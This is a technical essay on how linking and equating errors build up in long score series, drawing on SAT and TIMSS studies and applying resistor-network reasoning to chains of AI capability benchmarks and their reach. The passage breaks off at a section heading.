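In *A Scale Drift Study* (Liu, Curley and Low, 2009), candidates in 2005 took a 1994 form and a 2001 form of the SAT, so that one could be equated directly to the other. Between 1994 and 2001, the verbal scale had drifted upward and the mathematics scale downward, by similar amounts. *Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions SAT* (Haberman, Guo and colleagues, 2008) reports that average scores rose more in mathematics than in the verbal section between April 1995 and December 2003. Correcting for the drift would widen that difference.

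Haberman and colleagues also found the conversions very stable over those years, except for extreme raw scores. The two results are compatible, because conversions that vary little from one form to the next can still drift slowly. AI links are also weaker at the extremes, as their error grows with distance from the average capability of the overlapping models.

In *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012) compared a 2005 form with a 2010 form that candidates took in the same period. The reading and mathematics scales had drifted upward by at most 5 points on average, which accumulated random error may explain. The writing scale had drifted upward by 11 points, and they suspect other causes. If accumulated random error were typically 5 points, it would produce a drift of 11 or more points in either direction about once in 36 cases.

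These drifts are small compared with the uncertainty in one candidate's score. According to Time magazine, the standard error of measurement before 2005 was about 30 points per section. But they are large compared with the changes in average scores that Inside Higher Ed reported:

| Section | Average in 2006 | Average in 2010 | Reported change | Scale drift, 2005–2010 | Change without the drift |
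|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 503 | 501 | −2 | up to +5 | −2 to −7 |
| Mathematics | 518 | 516 | −2 | up to +5 | −2 to −7 |
| Writing | 497 | 492 | −5 | +11 | −16 |

The drift figures cover one more year than the averages, so the last column is approximate, but writing scores may have fallen about three times as far as the averages show.

Every shift these checks found in the verbal or reading scale was upward. The shifts occurred in 1948–1953, 1963–1973, 1994–2001 and 2005–2010, though the last was slight at most. If upward and downward shifts were equally likely, four independent shifts would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of link bias, and ageing vocabulary on the old forms could also produce it.

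### Going round in a circle

In circular equating, researchers convert scores on form X to form Y, then to form Z, and then back to X. Without any error, each score returns unchanged. This check is appealing because researchers know the right answer in advance.

Petersen, Cook and Stocking (1983), in *IRT Versus Conventional Equating Methods*, compared equating methods on the SAT's verbal and mathematics sections by linking a test form through a chain of other forms back to itself. Linear methods, which convert scores with a straight line, were adequate when the forms were reasonably parallel. Methods based on item response theory gave more stable results when the forms differed somewhat in content and length.

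However, a circle can close even when its links are wrong. Suppose three random groups of candidates each take one form and average 60 on X, 55 on Y and 52 on Z. Converting from X to Y subtracts 5 points, from Y to Z subtracts 3, and from Z back to X adds 8, so the total is zero. Now suppose the Y group happened to be strong, and an ordinary group would have averaged 53. The first conversion should then have subtracted 7 points and the second only 1. Both are wrong by 2 points, but in opposite directions, so the circle still closes.

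Wang, Hanson and Harris (1998), in *The Effectiveness of Circular Equating as a Criterion for Evaluating Equating*, proved that the circle always closes exactly when random groups take the forms in the same year. With groups from different years, random sampling error stops it from closing exactly, but the gap still doesn't reflect systematic error. Their simulations gave the same result for the more common design, in which different groups take forms that share some questions. They cite earlier work by Brennan and Kolen, who pointed out that doing no equating at all passes the test, since every score comes back unchanged, and showed that the test favours methods with fewer parameters.

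The same cancellation happens with AI benchmarks. If one set of models takes three benchmarks, the average drops in logits from each benchmark to the next add up to zero around the circle, even if developers tuned every model to one of the three. A circle can reveal random error in AI links only if the links use different models or different results. Even then, an error that makes one benchmark look 0.3 units too hard in both of its links cancels.

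Gafni and Melamed (1990), in *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*, tried a variation of the circular method with data from Israel's university admission test. Two groups of candidates had taken the same form, one in April 1985 and the other in June. They ran five chains from the April group back to itself, then ran the same chains with the June group at the end. They compared several linear methods on the test's five parts, which gave 25 comparisons for each pair of methods. The Tucker method looked much better against the Levine method when the chains returned to the April group. Levine had the smaller error in only 3 of those 25 comparisons, but in 13 of 25 when the chains ended with the June group.

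Equating the April and June groups directly gave generally smaller errors than equating them through a chain. But four-link chains weren't consistently worse than three-link chains, which Gafni and Melamed had not expected. The square-root law predicts a typical error only 15% larger for four links than for three, so a four-link chain would have a smaller error than a three-link chain about 45% of the time. Five chains are too few to detect such a small difference.

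In one of the study's chains, the Tucker method's errors were negative on all five parts of the test, so they added up in the total score. The other two methods each had negative errors on three parts and positive errors on two, so their errors partly cancelled out.

### Comparing two chains

If two chains connect the same forms and have independent random errors, the gap between their results is typically √2 times the error of either chain. For two chains of nine links with an offset error of 0.1 per link, each chain has an error of 0.3 and the typical gap is 0.42. A bias that both chains share doesn't affect the gap. With a shared bias of 0.03 per link, both chains would be wrong by 0.27 in the same direction and could still agree.

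*Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores* (Puhan, 2007) examined parallel chains and a single long chain, using data from three tests with pass marks. Different chains gave somewhat different conversions, but this had little effect on who passed. Puhan warns that new pass marks could change this result, and that tests without pass marks need a scale that is stable over most of its range. An AI capability series is more like a test without a pass mark, because researchers compare models across its whole range.

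Battauz's test, which detects when routes differ by more than chance would explain, also works when the links form a circle. In one simulation, neighbouring forms of 30 questions shared five questions. Battauz made two questions on each of two forms harder by 0.4, which moved the estimated offset along a four-link chain from −0.76 to −1.08. Making two of the five shared questions in a link harder by 0.4 raises the average of the five by 0.16, so two such links would account for a shift of about this size. The test detected the change more reliably as the number of candidates per form rose from 500 to 4,000. Links between AI benchmarks have far fewer models than that, so a similar test would detect only large biases.

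The closest real example of an accumulating error comes from a 2011 study by Guo and colleagues, which used operational and experimental SAT data from 44 administrations. The study examined what happens when each new form is linked to only one older form, and compared the results with the operational conversions, which the programme used to report scores. The operational conversions drew on multiple linking, which equates a new form to several old ones and averages the conversions (Liu, Guo and Dorans, 2014, *A Comparison of Raw‐to‐Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single‐ and Multiple‐Linking*).

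As the number of equatings grew, the single-link conversions moved further from the operational ones. Guo and colleagues also separated the variation in average scores and conversions into month and year effects. They found a seasonal pattern, and an instability in the single-link conversions that wasn't obvious in the operational data. They offered a random walk as the explanation.

The growing gap that Guo and colleagues found measures the disagreement between two estimates, not the error in either, because the operational conversions contain errors of their own. A steady bias in the individual links would also make the gap grow. Between the 11th and the 44th equating, the typical size of a random walk doubles while an accumulated bias quadruples, but a single walk can easily differ from the typical size. The results are therefore consistent with a random walk but do not rule out link bias.

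### Why AI links are probably worse

Exam programmes link forms built to the same specification, usually with large groups of candidates. Dorans and Haberman also describe the opposite case, with small, unrepresentative samples, groups of varying ability and vaguely specified tests. In that case, different equating methods give different results because they rest on different assumptions. Links between AI benchmarks have all of these problems, and the benchmarks often test different skills as well.

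The SAT scale drifted by 14 to 17 points between 1963 and 1973. That is about half the standard error of measurement of 30 points, if that error was similar in earlier decades. With eight overlapping models, the offset error of a single AI link is also half the noise in one model's result. Relative to the noise in a single result, one AI link typically adds about as much error as the SAT scale accumulated in a decade.

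AI researchers also can't easily repeat the most informative check. Candidates in 1973 could take a 1963 form and get informative scores, but benchmarks from 2019 are saturated. Current models may also have seen the questions in training, which would inflate their scores and make the chain appear to understate progress.

Researchers can use a benchmark with a shallow slope to make a rough check of the chain over a few years. WeirdML still separates GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5.2, so researchers could leave it out of the chain and compare the two models on it directly. But with the ECI's typical noise, comparing only these two models this way would give an error of about 11 points on a gap of 48. The result would also depend on WeirdML's slope, which researchers can estimate only by using other benchmarks.

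However, AI capability changes much faster than the average ability of exam candidates, so a chain too inaccurate to track the SAT average can still measure the overall growth in AI capability. A drift of 11 points was more than twice the reported change in SAT writing scores. In the earlier nine-link example, random offset errors came to only about 11% of the total change, not counting any unit errors or link bias.

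## How extra links and fixed reference models limit the drift

If each benchmark links only to the next, only one route connects the two ends of the chain. Real benchmarks form a network, because many models have scores on more than two benchmarks and a new benchmark usually overlaps with several older ones. Averaging over several routes reduces random error, and a rule from electrical circuits gives the size of the reduction.

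### Links as resistors

We can model linked benchmarks as an electrical network in which each benchmark is a point and each link is a resistor whose resistance is the variance of the link's offset error. If the link errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the best estimate of the distance between two benchmarks equals the electrical resistance between their points. The best estimate here is the most precise unbiased weighted sum of the measured offsets.

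*Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements* (Barooah and Hespanha, 2009) uses this rule to study sensors that can measure their positions only relative to nearby sensors. *Network meta-analysis and random walks* (2021) applies it to medical treatments that no trial has compared directly, and *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* (2026) uses it to place different measurement methods on one scale.

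The variances of links in a chain add, just as resistances in series do. A chain of n links, each with variance σ², therefore has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n, which is the square-root law again.

Resistors in parallel correspond to separate routes between the same two benchmarks. Suppose two routes have variances V₁ and V₂, and the estimate gives weight a to the first and 1 − a to the second. Its variance is a²V₁ + (1 − a)²V₂, which is smallest when a = V₂/(V₁ + V₂). The variance is then

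V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂)

which is also the formula for two resistors in parallel.

For example, a chain of three links, each with variance σ², has variance 3σ². Adding a direct link between its ends, also with variance σ², reduces the combined variance to 3σ² × σ²/(3σ² + σ²) = 0.75σ². With σ = 0.1, the error falls from 0.17 to 0.09 capability units. The direct link gets three quarters of the weight and would have an error of 0.10 by itself, so the chain adds little.

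A new link helps more if it spans more of the chain. In a chain of nine equal links, a second link between two neighbours lowers the variance from 9σ² to 8.5σ², while an equally precise link that spans three links lowers it to 6.75σ². But long links are rarely as precise as short ones, because the models score close to 100% on the old test or close to 0% on the new one. The direct link calculated earlier for two distant benchmarks had an error of 0.61. Adding such a link across a nine-link chain would lower the error only from 0.30 to 0.27.

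Adding a link, even a poor one, can't make the estimate worse if the links are weighted correctly. The correct weights depend on the size of each link's error, which researchers have to estimate. Giving the link with an error of 0.61 the same weight as the chain would raise the estimate's error to 0.34.

### Links to several successors

Now suppose every benchmark has an independent, equally good link to each of its w nearest successors. To find the variance per step, imagine an electric current flowing along a very long chain of this kind, with the voltage dropping by v at each step. A link that spans j steps has a voltage drop of jv, so it carries a current of jv/σ². Over any gap between neighbouring benchmarks pass one link of length 1, two of length 2 and so on up to w. The total current is therefore

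(v/σ²)(1² + 2² + … + w²)

Resistance is voltage divided by current, so the variance per step is

σ²/(1² + 2² + … + w²)

This gives σ² for one successor, σ²/5 for two and σ²/14 for three. The table shows the errors in capability units for σ = 0.1. They are slightly larger than the formula predicts because benchmarks at the ends of the chain have links on only one side.

| Steps | One successor | Two successors | Three successors |
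|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Part of the improvement comes from having more links. A nine-step chain has 24 links if each benchmark connects to up to three successors, compared with nine in the simple chain. But spreading 24 links evenly between neighbours would reduce the error only to 0.18, while including the longer links reduces it to 0.10.

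The variance still grows in proportion to distance, but more slowly. Barooah and Hespanha show that the number of links at each point doesn't determine how fast the variance grows. They compare three infinite networks in which every point has six neighbours. On a line where each point connects to the three nearest on either side, the variance grows in proportion to distance. On a flat triangular grid it grows with the logarithm of distance, and on a three-dimensional grid it never exceeds a fixed limit, because the number of separate routes between two points increases much faster.

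The network of links between AI benchmarks is close to a line. Whatever skill a benchmark tests, it can link only to others of similar difficulty, so every chain of links from 2019 to 2026 passes through the same narrow range of difficulty at each stage. Adding benchmarks at each stage reduces the variance per step, but as long as no link can span more than a few steps, no unbiased linear method can stop the variance from growing with distance.

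### When links share models

These gains assume independent links, but a single model often contributes to several links at once. Medical researchers face the same complication when one trial compares several treatments. *The bipartite structure of treatment-trial networks reveals the flow of information* (Davies, 2025) draws trials and treatments as two kinds of points and connects each trial to the treatments it tested. In one example, nine trials of psoriasis treatments have 28 treatment groups in total and contain 32 pairwise comparisons, of which only 19 are independent.

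For AI, models correspond to trials and benchmarks to treatments. Each score becomes a resistor with resistance τ² between a model and a benchmark, where τ is the noise in one model's result. A model tested on two benchmarks connects them by a path of resistance 2τ², and k such paths in parallel have resistance 2τ²/k, which matches the earlier σ². This version of the rule automatically accounts for shared models.

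Suppose the same eight models take Easy, Middle and Hard, and all their scores are informative. Their noise on Middle cancels, as before, so the error between Easy and Hard is 0.10 with or without a direct link. Treating the three links as independent would understate the error as 0.08.

Having each model take several tests is still very useful. For example, two plans might each use 16 scores per step. In the first, eight models take each pair of neighbouring benchmarks and no others. In the second, four new models start at each benchmark and take four in a row. With τ = 0.2, the variance per step is 0.01 in the first plan and 0.002 in the second, so the second gives a long chain about 55% less error with half as many models. But each model's four benchmarks have to fit within the 4.4 logits between scores of 10% and 90%, so neighbours can be at most about 1.5 logits apart.

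Benchmarks can also overlap. Ho and colleagues point out that their method would give a benchmark double weight if someone split it arbitrarily into two of similar difficulty, even though the data on individual questions would be the same. The two halves would look like parallel links, but a model with an unusual strength in that subject would do unusually well on both.

A single test programme can also supply most of the data. In Costa's record of AI progress, METR's time-horizon measurements account for 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally represented sources. The 52 results share tasks, software and statistical methods, so their errors may be correlated.

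Extra routes don't remove a bias they all share. If every link overestimates the distance it spans by 0.03 units per step, linking each benchmark to three successors reduces the random error over nine steps from 0.30 to 0.10, but the total error, including bias, falls only from 0.40 to 0.29.

Longer links do reduce a bias that occurs once per link regardless of length. In the three-link example, adding the direct link cuts such a bias from 3μ to 1.5μ. Tuning could cause this kind of bias if developers had tuned the overlapping models equally to every older benchmark. Adding more links between the same neighbouring benchmarks wouldn't reduce the bias in either case.

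### One route or several: the evidence from exams

Wiberg's December 2025 study seems to support using the simplest plan, while Liu and colleagues' 2014 study of the SAT supports using more links. Wiberg compared the four plans described earlier (one direct link and three chains) by simulating 39 cases, with different combinations of candidate ability, question difficulty and other features, and repeating each 500 times. The direct link had the least bias and, over most of the score range, the smallest standard errors. The longest chain had the most bias.

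The plans gave similar results with the real Swedish data, but in the simulations their results diverged more when the forms differed in difficulty or the groups in ability. Wiberg therefore recommends the least complex plan that exam security allows.

Liu and colleagues compared linking each new form to one, two or three old forms, averaging the conversions when there was more than one. With one old form, the scale drifted persistently, and the means and standard deviations of the scores became more variable over time. The conversions were much more stable with two or three. Liu and colleagues recommend linking to several forms whenever possible, although this means reusing more old questions and leaves less room for trying new ones.

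Wiberg suggests the conclusions may differ because the earlier study used a traditional equating method and a single real dataset, which gave no control over conditions. The resistance rule offers a simpler explanation. Wiberg used one route at a time, and the shortest route is best under the series rule, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged several links, which reduces random error under the parallel rule. With independent, equally precise links between every pair of Wiberg's four forms, combining all the routes would give a variance of 0.5σ², half that of the direct link alone. The actual gain would be smaller because the same anchor questions connected all four forms.

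The rule also gives a rough size for the gain from averaging. Suppose a programme links each new form to the m most recent forms, takes a simple average and never revises old scores. Over a long series, the variance per form is then

4σ²/(m(m + 1)²)

This is σ² for one old form, 0.22σ² for two and 0.083σ² for three. The best possible weighting would give 0.20σ² for two forms and 0.071σ² for three, so the simple average is nearly as good. These figures assume independent links. They fit the pattern in the SAT data, but Liu and colleagues couldn't observe the true error, so the data don't test them precisely.

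Better statistical methods can't make up for missing links. *Comparison of Simultaneous Linking and Separate Calibration with Stocking-Lord Method* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) simulated 15 exam administrations with 1,500 candidates each and compared linking them all at once with linking them one by one. Overall, the two approaches differed only trivially, though linking all at once was better at estimating how sharply questions separate candidates, and linking one by one was better at estimating question difficulty.

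One of their designs shared questions only between neighbouring administrations, so either method had only one route between administrations to use. They cite a study by Lu and Antal in which the simultaneous method did better when questions appeared in more than three administrations, and preferably more than five. The same limit applies to the joint fit behind the ECI.

### Checking whether routes agree

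Several routes also let researchers look for systematic errors. Battauz applied the route-comparison test described earlier to mathematics results from 10,029 students in the United States who took part in the international TIMSS 2015 study. Each student received one of 14 booklets, arranged in a ring so that each booklet shared questions with the next.

Battauz linked booklet 1 to booklet 8 in both directions around the ring, with seven links each way. The offset was −0.67 in one direction and +0.29 in the other, with standard errors of about 0.1. The students with booklet 8 came out as more able than those with booklet 1 by the first route and less able by the second. Chance would produce a disagreement this large less than once in a thousand tries.

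The likely cause is the order of the questions. Each booklet had two blocks of mathematics questions, and the second block of one booklet was the first block of the next. The shared questions looked easier in the next booklet, where students met them first, so the bias had the same sign at every link. If it explains the whole disagreement, it is roughly 0.07 per link, which is half the difference between the two routes, divided by seven. Battauz notes that TIMSS itself analyses all the booklets together, which can reduce the effect.

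The test worked because one route followed the order of the booklets and the other reversed it, so the bias had opposite signs in the two routes. Routes through AI benchmarks usually all run from older tests to newer ones. If developers have tuned models to the older test in each link, every route will exaggerate progress, and the routes may agree closely despite this shared bias. A comparison between tuned and untuned benchmarks, like the one Ho and colleagues made, is better suited to detecting it.

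### Adding models to old links

Researchers can also strengthen a link long after the period it covers, because the overlapping models don't have to date from that period. A small model released today may be no more capable than a frontier model from several years ago. If it has informative scores on two old benchmarks, it can link them as well as an old model can. This helps when the original data are sparse or the original models are no longer available.

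However, the gain may be small because many small models come from the same few developers or learn from the same larger models, so their strengths may be similar. If their noise has a correlation of 0.3, going from eight models to 32 reduces the offset error only from 0.18 to 0.16, instead of halving it.

New small models also can't extend a link's range, because a model of middling ability is too strong for a very easy test and too weak for a very hard one. A new model may also have seen an old benchmark's questions in training, which would bias the link in the same direction as tuning to the old test. Comparing offsets from old and new models on the same pair of benchmarks would help reveal this bias.

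Costa recommends planning such links in advance, with a panel of models or questions shared by the old and new versions of a benchmark. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample has a METR time horizon, although open-weight models are the easiest to run again years later because anyone can download and keep them.

*The Price of Intelligence* fixes benchmarks instead of models. It first fits ten benchmarks that connect its two eras and still separate recent models, so that newer benchmarks with few scores can't distort the link between the eras. Pairs of these benchmarks typically have a rank correlation of about 0.81. Its audit tests the ten for drift and refits the scale with a different set to see whether contamination matters. Fixing the benchmarks makes the link explicit and easier to check, but models will eventually saturate these ten too.

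### Frozen reference models

A panel of models that never change can show when a measuring instrument has changed, because if one of them gets a different result on the same test, its capability can't be the reason. This use is different from linking two benchmarks of different difficulty.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* with human ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro" because the model behind such a name can change.

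For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Such votes were already common at the start and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The rise also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared the same voters over time or controlled for the type of prompt. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but their relative preferences were stable in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

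Chen and colleagues then tested whether frozen models could correct for this shift. They took 18 models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each one, they:

1. estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes changed from month to month, using only pairs that did not include that model;
2. subtracted these monthly changes from the results for the model's own pairs;
3. measured the trend that remained.

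The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. Before it, 17 of the 18 models had a significant rise. Afterwards, three had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

The correction removed about 86% of the average trend because most of the shift was common to all the models. It would not remove a change that affects only one model. Prompts could still change over time, so Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of prompts and saved answers would be a stricter reference.

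Researchers could run a frozen panel of reference models before and after any change to a benchmark's questions, software or scoring, and measure the shift directly. Using the same panel for every version also prevents errors from accumulating across updates, because the difference between any two versions depends on only two sets of measurements, however many versions came between them.

But a frozen panel becomes less informative as other models improve. On Chatbot Arena, the average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against the average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. This is a gain of 245 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Five years of progress at that rate would raise the expected score to 99.6%, so comparing the oldest and newest models would provide almost no information.

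Researchers would therefore need to replace the panel from time to time and link each panel to the next, which creates another chain, though it can be shorter. If a series needs three links between panels instead of nine ordinary links, and each link has an error of 0.1, the total error is 0.17 instead of 0.30.

### Yardsticks that need fewer links

Measuring tasks by human working time avoids some links. METR's time horizons use minutes and hours, so researchers can time people on a new set of tasks without first converting its scores to the scale of an old set. In the resistor picture, each task set connects directly to a common point, human time. The distance between any two sets has a variance of 2h², where h is the error in calibrating one set, even if ten other sets came between them. If h is about 0.21 capability units, this is as precise as a nine-link chain with σ = 0.1.

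This works only if human times mean the same thing in every task set. Costa recommends specifying the participants' expertise, giving them matching tools and time limits, and recording repeated measurements and any exclusions. If the times for the longest tasks were 30% too high, the newest models' time horizons would also be about 30% too high, which is about 50 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The changes between METR's two versions also show that a common unit of time does not make different task sets interchangeable.

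New task sets are still necessary as models improve. An Anthropic text republished by 53AI cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* also describes METR's older benchmark as mostly saturated for 50% time horizons. Longer tasks take a lot of work to calibrate, since timing ten people on a 40-hour task takes 400 hours.

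Text-prediction loss may not require links between benchmarks, because researchers can test weak and strong models on the same text and there are no questions to saturate. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers in November 2026 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

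In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss figures but objected to using loss alone to set limits on AI development. Loss measures a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index called AECI. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower score (137 compared with 149).

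Anthropic also objects that developers can change the loss by adjusting the training setup or the format of the evaluation, and that a limit on loss could encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The last objection concerns limits on development rather than the measurement of past progress, but the first two matter for a long series. oaoage adds that each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Comparing levels would require every company to use the same text and method.

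In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A series based on loss would therefore miss about half of the progress that the ECI shows for open-weight models. Ivanov found similar results with code, web pages and other text, but is unsure whether they apply to the leading closed models. These results suit loss better to tracking pretraining over many years than to replacing a chain of capability benchmarks.

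## How far back a linked series can reach

The reach of a linked series is the number of links over which it can be used to answer a stated question within a stated error. People who ask whether accumulated error "swamps the trend" may have different questions in mind, and a chain that works well for one can be useless for another.

### Total progress and fixed gaps

Total progress is the easiest thing to measure, because offset errors shrink relative to the total change as the chain gets longer. Their share is σ/(g√n), where g is the frontier gain per link and n is the number of links. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so one link a year is a reasonable rough assumption, which makes g about 0.55. With σ = 0.1, the offset error is 18% of the total change after one link, 6% after nine and 2% after 100. Even if σ were 0.5, almost a full year of progress,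 the total change would be more than twice its typical error from the fourth link onwards.

The average rate of progress has the same relative error as the total change, because it is that change divided by a known number of years. If offset errors were the only problem and their mean were zero, researchers would gain by extending a series as far back as they could.

A fixed gap between two models is much harder to measure over a long chain. Suppose a recent small model looks δ units better than an old large one, and n links separate the benchmarks they took. The error grows with the chain but the gap doesn't. For the gap to be at least two standard errors, δ must be at least 2σ√n, so the reach is

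n = (δ/2σ)²

With δ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, this is 2.25, or two whole links. The table gives the reach in whole links for other values.

| Gap (capability units) | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 7 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 25 | 7 |

The σ of 0.18 is the earlier figure for eight overlapping models whose misses have a correlation of 0.3. Halving σ quadruples the reach, but requires four times as many overlapping models even if their misses are independent.

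These figures overstate the reach because they count only the error from the links. A model with four informative results, each with noise of 0.2, has an error of 0.1 in its own position. Two such models have a combined variance of 0.02. For a gap of 0.3 to be two standard errors, the total variance can be at most 0.0225, which leaves 0.0025 for the links, a quarter of what a single link adds. A gap of 0.3 is just measurable if both models were tested on the same benchmarks, but not if a link separates them. For a gap of 0.55, the reach falls from seven links to five.

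Comparing two models of similar capability rarely requires a long chain. A benchmark that suits one also suits the other, so researchers can give both the same tests if the older model still runs.

The ECI contains a pair much like the one in the example. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scores 6.8 points above the March 2023 GPT-4, or about 0.3 capability units. Their 90% intervals overlap, running from 128.5 to 135.0 for Llama 4 Maverick and from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gap would be almost exactly two standard errors. The errors probably aren't independent, since a mistake about a benchmark used to score both models shifts both scores, and the separate intervals don't show how much of the error is shared.

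Some questions depend on even smaller gaps. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's record run at the top of the ECI. In Epoch AI's trend data, the run began in March 2023 and ended in February 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, which scores only 0.3 points higher. Each model's interval is at least six points wide, so nobody can be confident that Claude 3 Opus was actually ahead. The length of the run is less sensitive to error. If GPT-4 were three points weaker, a version of GPT-4 Turbo would have overtaken it after about ten months, and if it were three points stronger, it would have led for about 15 months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index can therefore support a claim that GPT-4 led for roughly a year, but not a claim about which model ended its lead.

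### Offset and unit errors together

Unit errors take up a growing share of the total change as the chain gets longer, s√(n/3) by the earlier formula. If they are independent of the offset errors, the two variances add:

relative error of the total change ≈ √(σ²/(g²n) + s²n/3)

The numbers below illustrate this formula and don't come from a real series. They are calculated for a single route with one link a year, a gain of 0.55 units per link and σ = 0.1. The errors are independent, have a mean of zero and have the same typical size at every link. The anchor is at one end of the chain. The smallest value of s, 0.07, is the standard error implied by Costa's confidence intervals for two real links. The larger values show what happens if other links have larger errors.

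| Links | s = 0.07 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| 4 | 12% | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 14% | 35% | 52% |
| 16 | 17% | 46% | 69% |
| 36 | 24% | 69% | 104% |

With s = 0.07, the relative error is lowest, at about 12%, with four or five links. With s = 0.2 or 0.3, adding links reduces the error little or not at all, because the unit errors dominate almost from the start.

One way to define "swamping the trend" is a relative error of 50%, at which two standard errors equal the whole change. By the formula, this happens near 150 links for s = 0.07, 19 for s = 0.2 and 8 for s = 0.3. The formula leaves out products of errors, which matter in long chains, and including them lowers the figures to about 130, 16 and 7. Even then, the direction of progress would usually be clear, because unit ratios are always positive. Errors in them can make progress look much too large or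 too small but can't make it look like a decline.

A stricter standard allows far fewer links. If the total change must be known to within 25%, at one standard error, a chain can have about 37 links when s is 0.07 but only four when s is 0.2. When s is 0.3, even a single link is at the limit.

The answer therefore depends mostly on s, the number researchers know least about. A series from 2019 to 2026 would have about seven links, and the formula gives it an error of 13%, 31% or 46%, depending on which of the three values of s is right.

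Two findings give some reason to worry about the larger values. Costa's link between two versions of METR's time horizon stretched distances by about 20%, so assuming a simple shift would have caused an error of that size in the unit. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports an error rate of 43% in the three lower tiers of the first version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI corrects for this by rescaling the scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%.

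That correction turns scores of 10%, 30% and 50% into about 18%, 53% and 88%. In logits, the step from 10% to 30% grows from 1.35 to 1.65, but the step from 30% to 50% more than doubles, from 0.85 to 1.86. Without the correction, measuring the second step in units of the first would make it look about 44% too small. The calculation is only a rough guide to the effect on a full index, where many benchmarks contribute to each link, but it shows that an undetected ceiling can cause a unit error much larger than 7%.

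Over the short period that the ECI covers, the illustration gives about the right size of error. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 36 points above the GPT-4 of March 2023. The widths of their intervals in Epoch AI's data imply a standard error of about 9% of that difference if the errors are independent, and about 13% if one model's score is always too high when the other's is too low. For the same three and a quarter years, the formula with s = 0.07 gives 12%. This is only a weak check, because σ in the formula came partly from the ECI's noise estimates.

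Link bias adds the same percentage error at every chain length. A bias of 0.03 units per link adds 5%, and a bias of 0.12 units, which the test for tuning could not rule out, adds 22%. Combined with the random errors for s = 0.07, the larger bias raises the lowest possible error from 12% to 25%. If an error of 50% is acceptable, the reach falls only from about 150 links to about 125. But if the limit is 25%, only chains of four or five links would still qualify, instead of any chain of up to 37 links.

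### Adding the years before 2023

Ho and colleagues start their main analysis in 2023. Because the choice of starting year can itself lead to overfitting, they also report results with the series extended back to include earlier data, about 100 more scores.

| | From 2023 | With earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier gain per year | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.46 |
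| GPT-3 | – | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| Frontier forecast three years ahead | about 4.5 | about 3.8 |

Including the earlier scores moves each of the four recent models in the table by at most 0.04 units. However, it changes the trend by almost a quarter and lowers the forecast by 0.7 units, which is 15 months of progress at the faster rate.

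The confidence interval for the longer series is less than half as wide as the one for the shorter series, even though the earlier scores are less reliable. More years make the slope of a trend line more precise if each model's error is independent. But an error in a link shifts or stretches the scores of all the models beyond it together. Those scores can then lie close to a straight line with the wrong slope, so a narrow interval around the trend is weak evidence that link error is small.

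In the extended series, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (about 1.0 units) is larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (0.6), although many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. Ho and colleagues suggest that users may have seen the later improvement in smaller pieces, because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the early estimates may be wrong.

Random error alone could account for much of the difference. If each step spans two links, each with an offset error of 0.1, then each step has an error of 0.14 and the difference of 0.4 between them has an error of about 0.2, even if every unit ratio is exactly right. Errors in the unit ratios add to this. Even without offset errors, a measured ratio of 1.6 would rule out equal steps at two standard errors only if the chain between them had at most 11 links if s were 0.07, or one link if s were 0.2.

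### Why the scores can't settle it
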